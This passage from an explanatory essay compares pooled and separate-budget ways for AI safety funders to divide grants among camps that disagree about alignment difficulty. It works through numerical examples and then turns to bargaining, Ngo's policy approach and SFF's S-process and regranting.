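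4. Each project receives the sum of what the camps give it.

How far the results differ depends mostly on how quickly returns diminish.

### One budget spent both ways

If we leave out the broad project for now, the easy-world, middling-world and hard-world projects remain. With *logarithmic returns*, each doubling of a project's money adds the same amount of good. If $q_j$ is the probability that project $j$'s world is the real one and $m_j$ is the project's share of the money, the last dollar given to project $j$ does expected good in proportion to $q_j/m_j$. The best split makes this ratio equal for every project, so each project's share equals the probability of its world, $m_j=q_j$.

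The pooled funder therefore spends 42% on the easy world, 16% on the middling world and 42% on the hard world. With separate budgets, the optimists spend 84% of their half on the easy world, 16% on the middling world and almost nothing on the hard world, and the pessimists do the reverse. The totals are again 42%, 16% and 42%. The match is exact, because if $p_{ij}$ is the probability that camp $i$ gives to world $j$,

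$$\sum_i w_i\,p_{ij}=q_j,$$

whether the weights $w_i$ apply to beliefs or to money. It also requires *equal stakes*, meaning that each camp thinks the money could do the same total amount of good.

With *square-root returns*, four times the money does twice the good. *Metanormative Methods*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explains its Moral Parliament Tool, software for dividing money among moral views that uses these returns by default. The best shares are now proportional to the squares of the probabilities. The middling project gets 6.5% from the pooled funder and 3.4% from separate budgets. Each camp compares the middling world, at 16%, with a favourite at 84%, while the pooled funder compares it with two rivals at 42% each. Squaring widens the gap with the 84% favourite more. Still, separate budgets do only 0.3% less good.

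Now put back the broad project, which does 0.6 units of good in any world.

| Returns | Broad project's share, pooled | Broad project's share, separate | Good lost by separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 37.5% | 37.5% | None |
| Ten times the money does twice the good (Karnofsky's guess) | 42% | 36% | 0.2% |
| Square-root | 49% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 30% |

The optimists, the pessimists and the pooled funder all calculate the same loss in the last column, because the camps mirror each other and every split in the table treats the easy and hard worlds alike.

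With constant returns, each camp spends its whole half of the budget on its favourite project, one suited to a world where alignment is easy and the other to a world where it is hard. Each camp values this split at 0.42. Both would prefer to spend the whole budget on the broad project, which each values at 0.6.

| | Pessimists fund the broad project | Pessimists fund the hard-world project |
|---|---|---|
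| **Optimists fund the broad project** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.72 |
| **Optimists fund the easy-world project** | 0.72, 0.30 | 0.42, 0.42 |

Each camp gains 0.12 by funding its own project, whatever the other camp does. But when both do this, both end up worse off, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

### How a bargain recovers the loss

The camps can escape the dilemma by making a binding agreement to both fund the broad project. A funder can easily enforce the agreement because it pays out the money.

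The *Nash bargaining solution* is a standard way to predict or choose such agreements. Among the deals that leave everyone better off than the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets without a deal, it picks the one with the largest product of gains. If each camp would otherwise spend its own half, the disagreement point is 0.42 each. Putting everything into the broad project, as the pooled funder would, gives each camp a gain of 0.18, and no other division has a larger product.

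The deal works because each camp thinks the broad project is 71% as good as its favourite. Rethink Priorities gives a rule of thumb that two equal parties can compromise on a shared second choice if each thinks it more than half as good as their first. If the broad project were only 40% as good, each camp would prefer the split, and the pooled funder wouldn't fund it either.

With unequal weights, bargaining and pooling lead to different allocations. If the optimists have 75% of the weight, the pooled funder puts everything into the easy-world project, which it values at 0.63, just above the broad project. Separate budgets put 75% into the easy-world project and 25% into the hard-world project, a split worth 0.63 to the optimists and 0.21 to the pessimists. The camps can improve on this by moving equal amounts from both projects into the broad one until the hard-world project has no money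 left. Half the money then goes to the easy-world project and half to the broad project, which is worth 0.72 to the optimists and 0.30 to the pessimists. A version of Nash bargaining that gives the heavier camp more bargaining power ends within two percentage points of the same division.

Under the pooled belief, that deal is worth 0.616, compared with 0.631 for putting everything into the easy world and 0.526 for separate budgets without a deal. Bargaining therefore recovers most of the value lost by splitting the budget, and it still gives the minority something it wants, which the pooled funder does not.

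Rethink Priorities found such deals fairly rare in its tool, where the parties disagree about whether to help animals, people alive today or future generations. It expects them to be more common between similar worldviews, which share more values. Alignment camps that want the same outcome should therefore find compromises more easily than supporters of malaria nets and supporters of hen welfare do.

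### Ngo's case for combining policies

Richard Ngo, who defended separate budgets against Sempere, had made a more general case for them a year earlier in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022). He asks what people should do when they lack the time, information or understanding to merge clashing worldviews into a coherent whole. He proposes merging the worldviews' recommendations but keeping their credences separate. He counts scientific paradigms and individual people's perspectives as worldviews, so the two camps would qualify.

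Ngo calls the usual method the *epistemic approach*. It scores each worldview's accuracy, blends the credences according to the scores and acts on the blend. His alternative, the *policy approach*, uses each worldview's record to estimate how useful its advice is. It then combines the advice into a strategy, giving more weight to a worldview's advice where that advice is better and on decisions that matter more according to that worldview.

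He illustrates this with a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to the worldview's weight. The delegates spread their votes over the possible policies, and a lottery picks the winner, giving each policy a chance equal to its share of the votes. If the two camps had to choose one indivisible grant and each delegate voted for its favourite, the easy-world and hard-world projects would each have a 50% chance. Each camp would value that lottery at 0.42, the same as the split. The delegates would have to talk before voting to settle on the broad project.

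Ngo's first complaint about blending credences is that it can lose the connections between a worldview's answers, which critics also said of Bates's survey. Mixing lowered Bates's estimate, but it can also raise one. In Ngo's example, under one worldview you will probably get into MIT and regret going, and under another you will almost certainly be rejected but would love it. Suppose the first gives 90% to admission and 10% to being happy there, and the second gives the reverse. Each puts the chance of both at 9%, but averaging the answers first gives 50% for each, and so 25% for both.

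This complaint doesn't apply to a funder who averages the camps' final valuations, since the average of 9% and 9% is 9%. Ngo accepts this, but says that people usually blend credences question by question, and that final valuations often have no common unit. If one worldview favours changing the culture and the other favours technical research, it may be hard to compare their effects. Where values differ, the choice of unit can decide the result, as it did with the chickens. Some philosophers would rescale each side's values to have the same spread. Ngo objects that the spread depends on how one lists the options, such as whether a trip to Paris counts as one plan or as a separate plan for each mode of travel and date.

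The two alignment camps measure value in the same unit, so this complaint applies only to the extent that they also disagree about what happens once AI is aligned.

His distinction between accurate predictions and useful advice is more relevant to grants. Someone who never believes extreme claims will be right far more often than wrong, but could miss the one or two extreme claims that mattered. Someone badly overconfident may still recommend the right things, because overconfidence need not change the order of the options. For example, if the pessimist camp's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, its probability for the hard world would fall from 84% to 69%, but the hard-world project would still beat the broad one. With logarithmic returns and only the three specialised projects, however, the camp would spend 24% of its money on the middling world instead of 16%. A camp's confidence therefore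 matters more when it divides a budget than when it picks one project.

Ngo also worries that anyone who gives equal weight to all equally credible people will almost never act on their own opinion. A funder collecting expert views might accept that, but it would be worse for a specialist grantmaker who understands one approach very well and the others only roughly.

### Ngo's answers to the obvious objections

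Two policies can be harder to combine than two probabilities. If one worldview implies going left and the other implies going right, you can't do both. Ngo replies that real decisions offer many options, which leaves room for compromise. With spending, each side can use its share of the money on what it cares about most, and half the money usually does much more than half the good. The last row of the earlier table shows how much the case for splitting the money depends on this pattern holding.

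Another objection is that advice is harder to score than predictions, because people follow only some of the advice they receive, which leaves less to learn from. Ngo concedes that most people will end up judging worldviews by their predictions, but he wants them to treat predictions as a stand-in for the quality of a worldview's advice. He would give more credit for predictions that are novel and right about the direction than for precise calibration.

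A worldview might also deserve more influence over some people or situations than others. Ngo imagines the delegates trading influence before they know which world they will live in, giving up influence over worlds they think unlikely in return for more over those they think likely. For example, the optimists could let the pessimists control all the money if the difficulty turns out to be above level 6, in return for controlling all of it if the difficulty is below level 6. Ngo says nobody has yet worked out the details.

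The last objection is that negotiation creates worse problems than the one it is meant to solve. Delegates must understand one another to negotiate well, and people couldn't do that in the first place. They might also threaten each other or misstate their priorities. Ngo answers that people find simple, good-faith negotiation intuitive, even if the ideal version is very complicated. In the example of the broad project, each camp only needs to know that the other also values it at 0.6.

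### Should a funder open the black box?

The main criticism in the comments was that the policy approach goes in the wrong direction. The commenter argued that a worldview usually includes strong claims about only a few things, so two worldviews seldom conflict directly. When they do, the commenter favored examining the reasoning behind each one. Blending credences already treats each worldview as a black box, and blending policies makes that reasoning even harder to examine.

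He illustrated this with alignment. Yudkowsky's view, as he described it, doesn't strongly predict any one feature of AI, but it rules out every combination of features that would make alignment easy. Another researcher might hold that some general method solves most problems most of the time and so will solve alignment too. Both rules have done well on other questions, but they contradict each other here. He thought one of them must fail to carry over to alignment, and that nobody yet knows which. He recommended studying when and why each rule works. He thought that forcing an answer without that study makes a person's beliefs less accurate.

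Ngo agreed that examining the details behind each worldview is better where someone can do it. But people with different broad worldviews disagree even when neither side knows the details. An environmentalist who knows little economics and a neoliberal who knows little ecology may each be confident that the details will prove them right. Paul Christiano claims that there is a workable combination of features and Yudkowsky claims that there isn't, so it is hard to build one consistent worldview from both. Their recommendations might still be almost entirely compatible. Ngo and the critic ended closer to agreement than they began, and the critic acknowledged that they might be in "violent agreement".

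A funder can't postpone every grant until it understands both camps, but it can pay people to investigate why they disagree. An answer would change the weights given to each camp, and the funder could use the new weights whether it pools the camps' beliefs or gives them separate budgets. The critic's point counts most against a funder that sets up separate budgets and stops asking questions, since separate budgets don't in themselves prompt the camps to explain their views.

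Ngo goes further in a later post, *Frames in context*, arguing that ways of seeing the world, which he calls frames, can overlap and aren't simply true or false. If he is right, a camp's weight can't always be the probability that it alone is right, and the funder can't always update it by Bayes' rule. The two invented camps avoid this problem because both give probabilities for the same number, but real experts partly agree and use different concepts, so they may not avoid it.

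### How far to defer to Yudkowsky

A month before his post, Ngo had argued about a real case. In his essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had treated human extinction from misaligned AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give this estimate more weight than that of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

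Garfinkel relied on Yudkowsky's record of forecasts. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and, by default, human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a small group with little computing power to make a breakthrough, after which the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. AI progress has instead depended on huge amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad examples and that a fuller survey would look better. He later admitted that he hadn't properly weighed this record against Yudkowsky's early insight, but he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

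Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but objected that people who make no bold claims have nothing on their record to criticise, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record. He argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable credences, and that it matters to a funder whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

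Both points have merit, because the two procedures use Yudkowsky's views differently. Suppose a funder gives his camp 15% of the weight and everyone else 85%, and his camp puts the risk at 99% while the others put it at 10%. The pooled risk is 23%. Cutting his camp's weight to 5% lowers the pooled risk to 14%, and a smaller cut combined with an adjustment for overconfidence can do the same. With separate budgets, the funder doesn't calculate a pooled risk. Adjusting the camp's estimate from 99% to 60% may leave its favourite grants unchanged, but cutting its weight from 15% to 5% takes away two thirds of its money.

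Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed Ngo on this in the comments. He asked how much a funder should spend on an organisation to make Yudkowsky himself more productive. By Shah's rough guess, based on second-hand reports, Yudkowsky would value it 1,000 times as highly as all other alignment work. Shah himself would value it 10 to 100 times less than the rest, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Ngo thought the gap was much smaller in practice. He assumed that the value depended on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few claims, which Yudkowsky might think 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Halving the 90% for overconfidence and giving it a weight of 30% makes the organisation about twice as valuable as it looks on Ngo's own view:

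$$0.3\times0.9\times0.5+0.7\times0.1=0.205.$$

Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare costs and benefits, because it seemed to imply that no project could be more than about ten times better than one a critic prefers. Ngo replied that estimates can differ by orders of magnitude within a worldview. Once a worldview has even 1% of the money, its favourite projects are effectively on a par with everyone else's, which he saw as a strength of the method.

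Shah then restated Ngo's method as dividing resources among a panel of experts in proportion to their weights, and Ngo accepted this with some changes. Shah called the method reasonable but said the weights still matter a great deal, because moving an expert from 10% to 20% doubles their resources. Ngo expected the experts to trade so that each kept the decisions they cared about most. Shah answered that they all want more money and time, and trading can prevent waste but can't create more of either.

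Another reason Ngo thought the weights unimportant for alignment money was that in 2022 people didn't know how to use more of it. That is much less convincing now that Coefficient Giving is on track to spend over $1 billion on AI safety in a year. Shah is right about budgets of that size, because raising one camp's share of $1 billion from 10% to 20% moves $100 million.

They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Shah scored three measures out of ten for how easy they are to judge and how well they predict an expert's future impact:

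| What the funder judges | Ease | Link to future impact |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's stated beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| How coherent the expert's view is | 3 | 2 |
| How well the expert's past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 |

These ratings are one person's impressions. Ngo rated coherence much higher, because he thinks the biggest successes often come from strong, coherent views. Shah replied that most people who count as experts are already coherent. The best measure is the hardest to use, and Shah recommended combining all the measures intuitively.

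### When one camp's grants affect the other's

The simple calculation for separate budgets assumes that neither camp's grants affect what the other's achieve. If the easy-world project does 0.5 units of harm in the hard world, then with constant returns and no bargain, the pessimists value the split at 0.21 instead of 0.42, because they think the optimists' grants undo half the good their own grants do. The pooled funder would buy the broad project instead.

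Separate budgets work even worse when each camp thinks the other's spending does harm. If the optimists fund a campaign to speed up AI development and the pessimists fund one to slow it down, the campaigns could cancel out and both budgets would be wasted. Rethink Priorities cites Toby Ord's example of donors to gun-rights and gun-control groups, who would both do better by giving to the poverty charity Oxfam. Each donor only has to slightly prefer Oxfam to nothing. Without such a conflict, each donor would have to think the compromise at least half as good as their favourite. Conflict therefore makes deals easier to find, provided that the parties can trust each other.

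It also makes threats possible, because a camp could propose a grant it doesn't much want so that the other camp will pay to stop it. Rethink Priorities asks whether such extortion should be allowed and how to forbid it, but doesn't settle either question. The funder could guard against it by asking every camp to value each proposed grant and refusing any grant whose weighted average value is negative. The easy-world project would pass with an average of 0.21, but it would fail if it did more than one unit of harm in the hard world.

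The opposite problem arises when both camps want the same project. Each may hold back because the other will pay, which economists call *free-riding*. With logarithmic returns and all four projects again, the broad project gets 37.5% of the money if each camp ignores the other's spending. That share changes if each camp allows for what the other gives.

| Project | Each camp ignores the other's spending | Each camp allows for it |
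|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 26% | 34% |
| Middling world | 10% | 6% |
| Hard world | 26% | 34% |
| Broad | 37.5% | 25% |

When each camp has its own budget, each has a sensible reason to spend too little on broad projects, which help whether alignment is easy or hard. The optimists see that the pessimists are already supporting this work, so they gain more by putting their next dollar into projects that help if alignment is easy. The pessimists reason the same way about projects for the hard case. Both camps would be better off if each spent as though it were alone. By its own valuation, each loses as much from free-riding as it would from a cut of about 6% to the whole budget. Free-riding would reduce funding for work such as training new researchers, measuring progress in AI and running shared computing facilities. The funder can avoid this by paying for such projects before dividing the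 rest of the money.

### When a camp says its money would do far more good

The exact match between the procedures disappears if one camp thinks that money can achieve more. Suppose the pessimists say that the neglected work they favour would do $s$ times as much good as the optimists expect from their own. With logarithmic returns, the pooled funder behaves as if the pessimists' weight were

$$\frac{w_P\,s}{w_O+w_P\,s},$$

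where $w_O$ and $w_P$ are the two camps' original weights. If $s$ is 5, the pessimists' weight rises from 50% to 83%. Of the money for the three specialised projects, 70% goes to the hard world and 14% to the easy one. If $s$ is 1,000, their weight is 99.9% and the optimists' views stop mattering. Separate budgets still give 42%, 16% and 42%, whatever $s$ is.

Which result is better depends on whether the claim is true. If the funder believes a false fivefold claim, the resulting division is as bad as losing 22% of its budget. If the funder ignores a true one, the loss is equivalent to 18%. These losses are nearly equal, so the funder's choice should depend on whether the claim is likely. For a thousandfold claim, the equivalent losses are 85% for wrongly believing it and 43% for wrongly ignoring it. A fixed budget therefore gives more protection as claims become more extreme. Ngo had this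 danger in mind when he warned that a worldview susceptible to *Pascal's mugging*, an argument based on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, could end up determining every decision.

Separate budgets work badly when one camp thinks no alignment grant will help. These pessimists don't affect a pooled funder's ranking of grants, but with separate budgets they control half the money and have nothing to spend it on. Shah and Ngo discussed a similar case, an expert who predicts technology well but believes that nobody can change its course. Shah thought a delegate representing this expert would have votes but no reason to use them. Ngo pointed out that if the expert came to think one policy very slightly better than the others, the delegate would use all its votes to support it. A funder can deal with this by letting the camps trade, or by asking for money back from a camp that can't name a grant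 it thinks worthwhile.

### What theories of moral uncertainty add

Philosophers have studied these procedures mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The standard proposal, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, works much like pooled allocation, with moral theories in place of the camps. It also lets a theory with enormous stakes dominate the decision, which philosophers call *fanaticism*.

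Others start from budgets proportional to credence. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* begins with a donor torn only between two theories, one favouring global health and the other the long-term future. If she has 60% credence in the first theory, it seems natural to give it 60% of her donations. Lloyd adds trade and contracts between the theories. *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), by Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a charity-research organisation, explores a similar arrangement, in which agents for each theory receive resources in proportion to its credence and then bargain.

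Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supported it, and they develop a bargaining theory that does. They also point out that proportional splitting seems right in their central example because the charities that the two theories favour don't affect each other. Alignment grants often affect each other, as the cases of harm and free-riding show, so a funder can't rely on the same intuition for them.

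Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt instead model the choice as Nash bargaining between parts of the same person. In a 2019 early version of *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, they found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than the standard method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, but tentatively judged it inferior overall. In the 2024 published version, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a variant of the standard method that puts the theories' values on a common scale. One difficulty they identify is that the Nash solution can change depending on whether the parties bargain over all their decisions at once or one at a time. A funder would have this problem too, since a camp that narrowly loses every separate grant decision might have won several if all the grants had been decided together.

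The strongest reason for bargaining in this literature is that moral theories may have no common scale. The alignment camps do have one, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt begin with an ordinary factual question, whether to pack waterproofs when it might rain, and treat each choice as a gamble. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely weighs the trouble of carrying waterproofs against the discomfort of getting wet, and doesn't reserve 40% of the suitcase for the chance that it stays dry. Likewise, a funder needs to expect that dividing the money will do more good, because fairness doesn't entitle a factual belief to a share.

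A funder may have reason to give each camp its own budget if it distrusts its own calculations. *The train to crazy town* argues that weighing all the stakes centrally, and perhaps putting everything into the option that comes out ahead, might suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else. This argument applies equally to factual and moral disagreement, since an enormous estimate in the calculation could be a mistake in either case.

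Betting between camps carries over especially well from moral theories to alignment. Rethink Priorities notes that moral theories may have no factual disagreements to bet on, whereas alignment camps disagree almost entirely about facts. In the earlier example, the pessimists gave an experimental result a probability of 0.6 and the optimists gave it 0.2. Suppose each camp has half the budget and values its money logarithmically. The fair price for a dollar that pays out only if the result occurs is then 40 cents, the average of their probabilities. After they bet, the pessimists will hold three quarters of the budget if the result occurs and one third if it doesn't, with the rest going to the optimists.

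| | Optimists' share | Pessimists' share |
|---|---|---|
| The result occurs | 25% | 75% |
| It doesn't occur | 67% | 33% |

Both camps welcome the bet, because each expects to hold 58% of the money on average. After the bet settles, each camp's share of the money equals its new weight under Bayes' rule. So with logarithmic returns and equal stakes, separate budgets with betting and a pooled budget with updated weights lead to the same allocation, both before and after the evidence arrives. Betting also removes the temptation to explain away a surprising result, since the camp loses the money anyway. But the bets must be on questions that will be answered in time, which rules out alignment difficulty itself, and neither camp should be able to influence the outcome.

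### When each procedure does better

Pooled allocation does better than separate budgets when each extra dollar does about as much good as the last and a broad project is good enough for every camp. This is most likely when the funder is small compared with the field or is choosing one large grant. Pooling also does better when the camps' grants interfere with each other or when both camps want the same shared work, because a single decision-maker can count effects that each camp would ignore. It requires the camps to state their valuations in a common unit and the funder to check unusually large claims about what money can do.

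Separate budgets do better when the funder can't check those claims. If returns diminish as fast as Karnofsky guessed, this protection gives up about 0.2% of the good in the example, and a single extreme claim that the pooled funder wrongly believes can lead to a much larger loss. Separate budgets also suit camps whose members know things they can't easily express as a probability distribution, such as which young researchers are promising. Ngo's argument is strongest here, since the people who understand an approach best can act on what they know without explaining it to someone else.

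Separate budgets need rules to work well. The funder should pay for shared projects first, let the camps make deals and bets with each other, and refuse grants whose average valuation across the camps is negative. The last rule uses pooled beliefs, so a funder with separate budgets still has to ask each camp what it thinks of the other's grants. If no camp will answer, or if the funder can't enforce the deals, separate budgets are safe only when the camps' projects are independent and returns diminish quickly.

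## How do AI safety funders share decisions among evaluators who disagree?

The *S-process*, short for "simulation process", is one working version of separate budgets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses it to recommend grants to Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and funds a wide range of AI safety work. SFF recruits a panel of evaluators, called recommenders, for each round. The 2025 panel had twelve, including Nate Soares, who proposed the sharp left turn.

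### How the S-process divides the money

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, describes the procedure as a recommender saw it:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each application they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
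3. Tallinn decides how much money each recommender will direct.
4. A computer cycles through the recommenders. On each turn, the recommender's next $1,000 goes to the application they value most, given what it has already received from everybody. This continues until the money runs out.

Tallinn sets the recommenders' budgets with his own curves, which show how much he values the next dollar each recommender would direct. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he could also adjust the final amounts, and he can still make grants that the process didn't recommend.

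The S-process mostly gives recommenders separate budgets. They don't submit probabilities, so it doesn't merge their beliefs, except when they persuade one another in discussion. A recommender's curves determine only how that recommender's own share is spent, so inflating all the curves brings in no extra money.

The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated evaluator that merges the other evaluators' judgements of value. Its curves are the average of theirs, scaled to give each person equal influence. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

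### The two camps in an S-process

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two recommenders, an optimist and a pessimist, who direct half each. They value the first dollar to each of the four projects as before. The optimist gives the easy-world project 0.84, the pessimist gives the hard-world project 0.84, and both give the broad project 0.60. Suppose also that the value of each additional dollar to a project falls linearly, reaching zero at $1 million.

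Each recommender first funds their favourite project. Once it has received about $286,000, its next dollar is worth only 0.60, so they begin to fund the broad project too. Regranting, in which each evaluator spends a sum without a shared calculation, gives a different result if the two evaluators can't see each other's grants.

| Procedure | Easy world | Hard world | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the valuations, then spend | $259,000 | $259,000 | $481,000 |
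| S-process | $412,000 | $412,000 | $176,000 |
| Two regrantors who can't see each other's grants | $375,000 | $375,000 | $250,000 |

The S-process gives the broad project the least because each recommender relies on the others to fund it. By both camps' estimates, this division would do about 9% less good than averaging the valuations first.

Adding a synthetic mean with a tenth of the money doesn't help the broad project in this example. The mean's whole $100,000 goes to that project, but the two recommenders cut their own contributions by a total of $100,000, so the project still gets $176,000. The project gains only if the mean controls more than about 18% of the money.

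A project that only one evaluator values does much better under the S-process than under averaging. If five optimists and one pessimist have equal budgets, the pessimist's whole share, $167,000, goes to the project designed for a world where alignment is hard. A funder who averaged the six valuations would give that project nothing.

Mowshowitz's decisions in 2024 are an example of free-riding. He gave much less weight to projects that build up the field or bring in new researchers, partly because he expected other recommenders to rate them highly. He also thought METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did great work, but because other donors knew that too, he saved his money for projects that would struggle to find funding elsewhere.

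### What the 2025 round paid

SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. About $9.7 million of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86% of the round went to AI.

SFF ran two smaller panels alongside the main one, to give extra attention to fairness and to freedom.

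| Panel | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Money directed | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |

On average, a recommender on the freedom panel directed nearly eight times as much money as one on the fairness panel. Shah's warning that the weights matter a great deal applies here, since a project favored by only one recommender could do very well or badly depending on that recommender's panel.

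Several large grants depended on a few people. The pessimists at MIRI got $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from the freedom panel and none came from the synthetic mean. Ovelle Bio, a company, got $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. SFF says the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

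FAR AI, an alignment research organisation, had the opposite pattern. Of its $919,000, $676,000 came from the synthetic mean's allocation and the rest from the three panels. It looks like a project that many people find fairly good, but the published table doesn't show whether the recommenders would have given more if the mean's allocation hadn't come first.

Of the 88 recommendations in the table, 33 got money from only one of the three panels and nine from all three. These counts indicate disagreement only roughly, because a recommender who likes a project has no reason to fund it once others have given it enough. The recommenders' own curves would be better evidence. SFF allows recommenders to publish theirs, but its table gives totals for each panel.

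The recorded curves allow the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to estimate how it would distribute more money. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates distributing an extra $5 million or $15 million. METR would get $220,000 of the smaller sum and $1.21 million of the larger one, the biggest gain of any organisation on the list. This fits Mowshowitz's description of METR as an organisation that people admire but don't rank first, and it suggests that widely liked projects gain most once the recommenders have funded their favourites.

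### Regranting

In *regranting*, a funder gives each of several chosen people a budget to spend by their own judgement. The online funding platform Manifund has run regranting programmes. The evaluators' beliefs and valuations stay separate, and there may be no joint calculation. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that the method suits a fast-growing field because many people each know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. It also argues that finding such people and raising the budgets of those who choose well is easier than hiring and managing a large staff of professional grantmakers.

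A regrantor can fund a project they love as soon as they decide to, up to the limit of their budget, without consulting anyone else. A project that every regrantor finds fairly good could get money from several of them, or from none if each has a different favourite and assumes that someone else will fund this one. The $250,000 in the earlier table is based on the assumption that regrantors ignore one another. If they publish their grants as they make them, they can avoid paying twice for the same work, but they can also leave others to fund projects they want to see funded.

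A funder that wants to give larger budgets to people who choose well needs a way to identify them. SFF does this partly through *speculation grants*, quick grants that 30 to 40 trusted people make before the main round. If the recommenders later rate a speculation grant highly, the person who made it gets the money back, or more. This rewards good judgement only to the extent that the recommenders have good judgement themselves. Speculators who back projects that no recommender likes use up their budgets, so they have a reason to fund what they expect the recommenders to like instead of what they themselves think is best.

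Speculation grants also largely determine which applications the panel sees. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A project therefore usually needs support from at least one speculator and then from at least one recommender.

### Committees that score or vote

A grantmaking committee can average its members' scores or take a vote, and fund the projects that pass. With one pessimist among six members, the hard-world project averages 0.14 and the broad project 0.60, so the committee would fund only the broad project at any pass mark between those figures. A majority vote would give the same result if members voted for projects they scored above 0.5.

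Averaging scores combines members' judgements of value, so it ranks grants as a linear pool of their beliefs would, provided everyone scores on the same scale. That condition is hard to meet. On a scale of one to ten, a member who thinks one grant is 100 times as good as another can score it at most ten times as high. This limits the effect of exaggerated scores, but it also hides real differences that large.

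Committees have other advantages. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the S-process with a foundation whose staff make the decisions. A foundation can assign someone to follow each grantee from year to year, negotiate conditions, keep sensitive grants private and act quickly. It can also create new projects, which is hard for a panel recruited for a few months. The essay acknowledges that foundations tend to become cautious and settle on one viewpoint.

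The essay's other concern is the *unilateralist's curse*. When any of several people can fund a project alone, the person who most overrates a harmful project funds it. Refusing grants with a negative average value would help, but a disendorsement in the S-process doesn't block a grant. Tallinn can step in himself, so the protection depends on his attention.

Oliver Habryka, who has worked on the S-process software, replies that in the S-process, evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another in front of the funder. He argues that foundation staff share a reputation and so have a reason to appear to agree. Open criticism is an advantage of the S-process for a funder who wants to know how much the experts disagree, even if the final grants are no better.

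### Changes and complaints in 2026

In 2026, Habryka launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that extends the S-process to many funders. According to his announcement, every participant ranks the projects they would fund and sets the most they would give each one. A funder can also rank evaluators, for instance by backing Alice until her next recommendation is only as good as Bob's. When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

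This gives the two camps with equal budgets the same division as taking turns, so the broad project would still get $176,000. Sharing the cost makes the split fair, but it doesn't change what each camp would rather fund with the money it saves. Participants on the platform can't veto each other's grants.

The platform expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and planned to announce recommendations by 22 October. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that focuses almost exclusively on AI, planned to contribute about $2 million. A fund like this can keep its own way of making decisions and enter the result as a single ranking. Its committee's average is then one of several rankings, so another evaluator can still support a project that the committee rejects.

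For 2026, SFF also added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2–4 million. Fixing a budget for each theme protects those causes from recommenders who care mostly about AI, much like Coefficient Giving's division of its budget by worldview.

Zach, a 2026 recommender, writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that some recommenders' curves didn't match their beliefs. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after Zach objected. Another participant in the round thought the limit made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Zach suspects that the curves for matching pledges are worse, because several people probably kept the default settings.

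This matters more than the software bugs he also describes. The S-process uses the curves as drawn, so a mistake in drawing one affects the grants just as a real disagreement would. The curves have improved since 2021, when recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which money stopped being useful, and how the curve bent between those points. By 2024 they could say that an applicant should get $100,000 urgently and nothing more.

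Recommenders also have little time. SFF asked each for 30 hours of work, which Zach and Mowshowitz both exceeded, and the 2026 panel had about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. The head of the company that runs SFF's software replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of them. With so little time, many valuations are first impressions, and the synthetic mean treats them the same as careful ones.

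Zach guesses that SFF's grants achieve probably more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. Mowshowitz (2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*) calls the specific criticisms valid but remains positive overall after four rounds. Both are insiders judging by their own standards, and neither compares SFF's results with those of a committee or a group of regrantors given the same applications. SFF's announcements list recipients and amounts, but not what earlier grants achieved.
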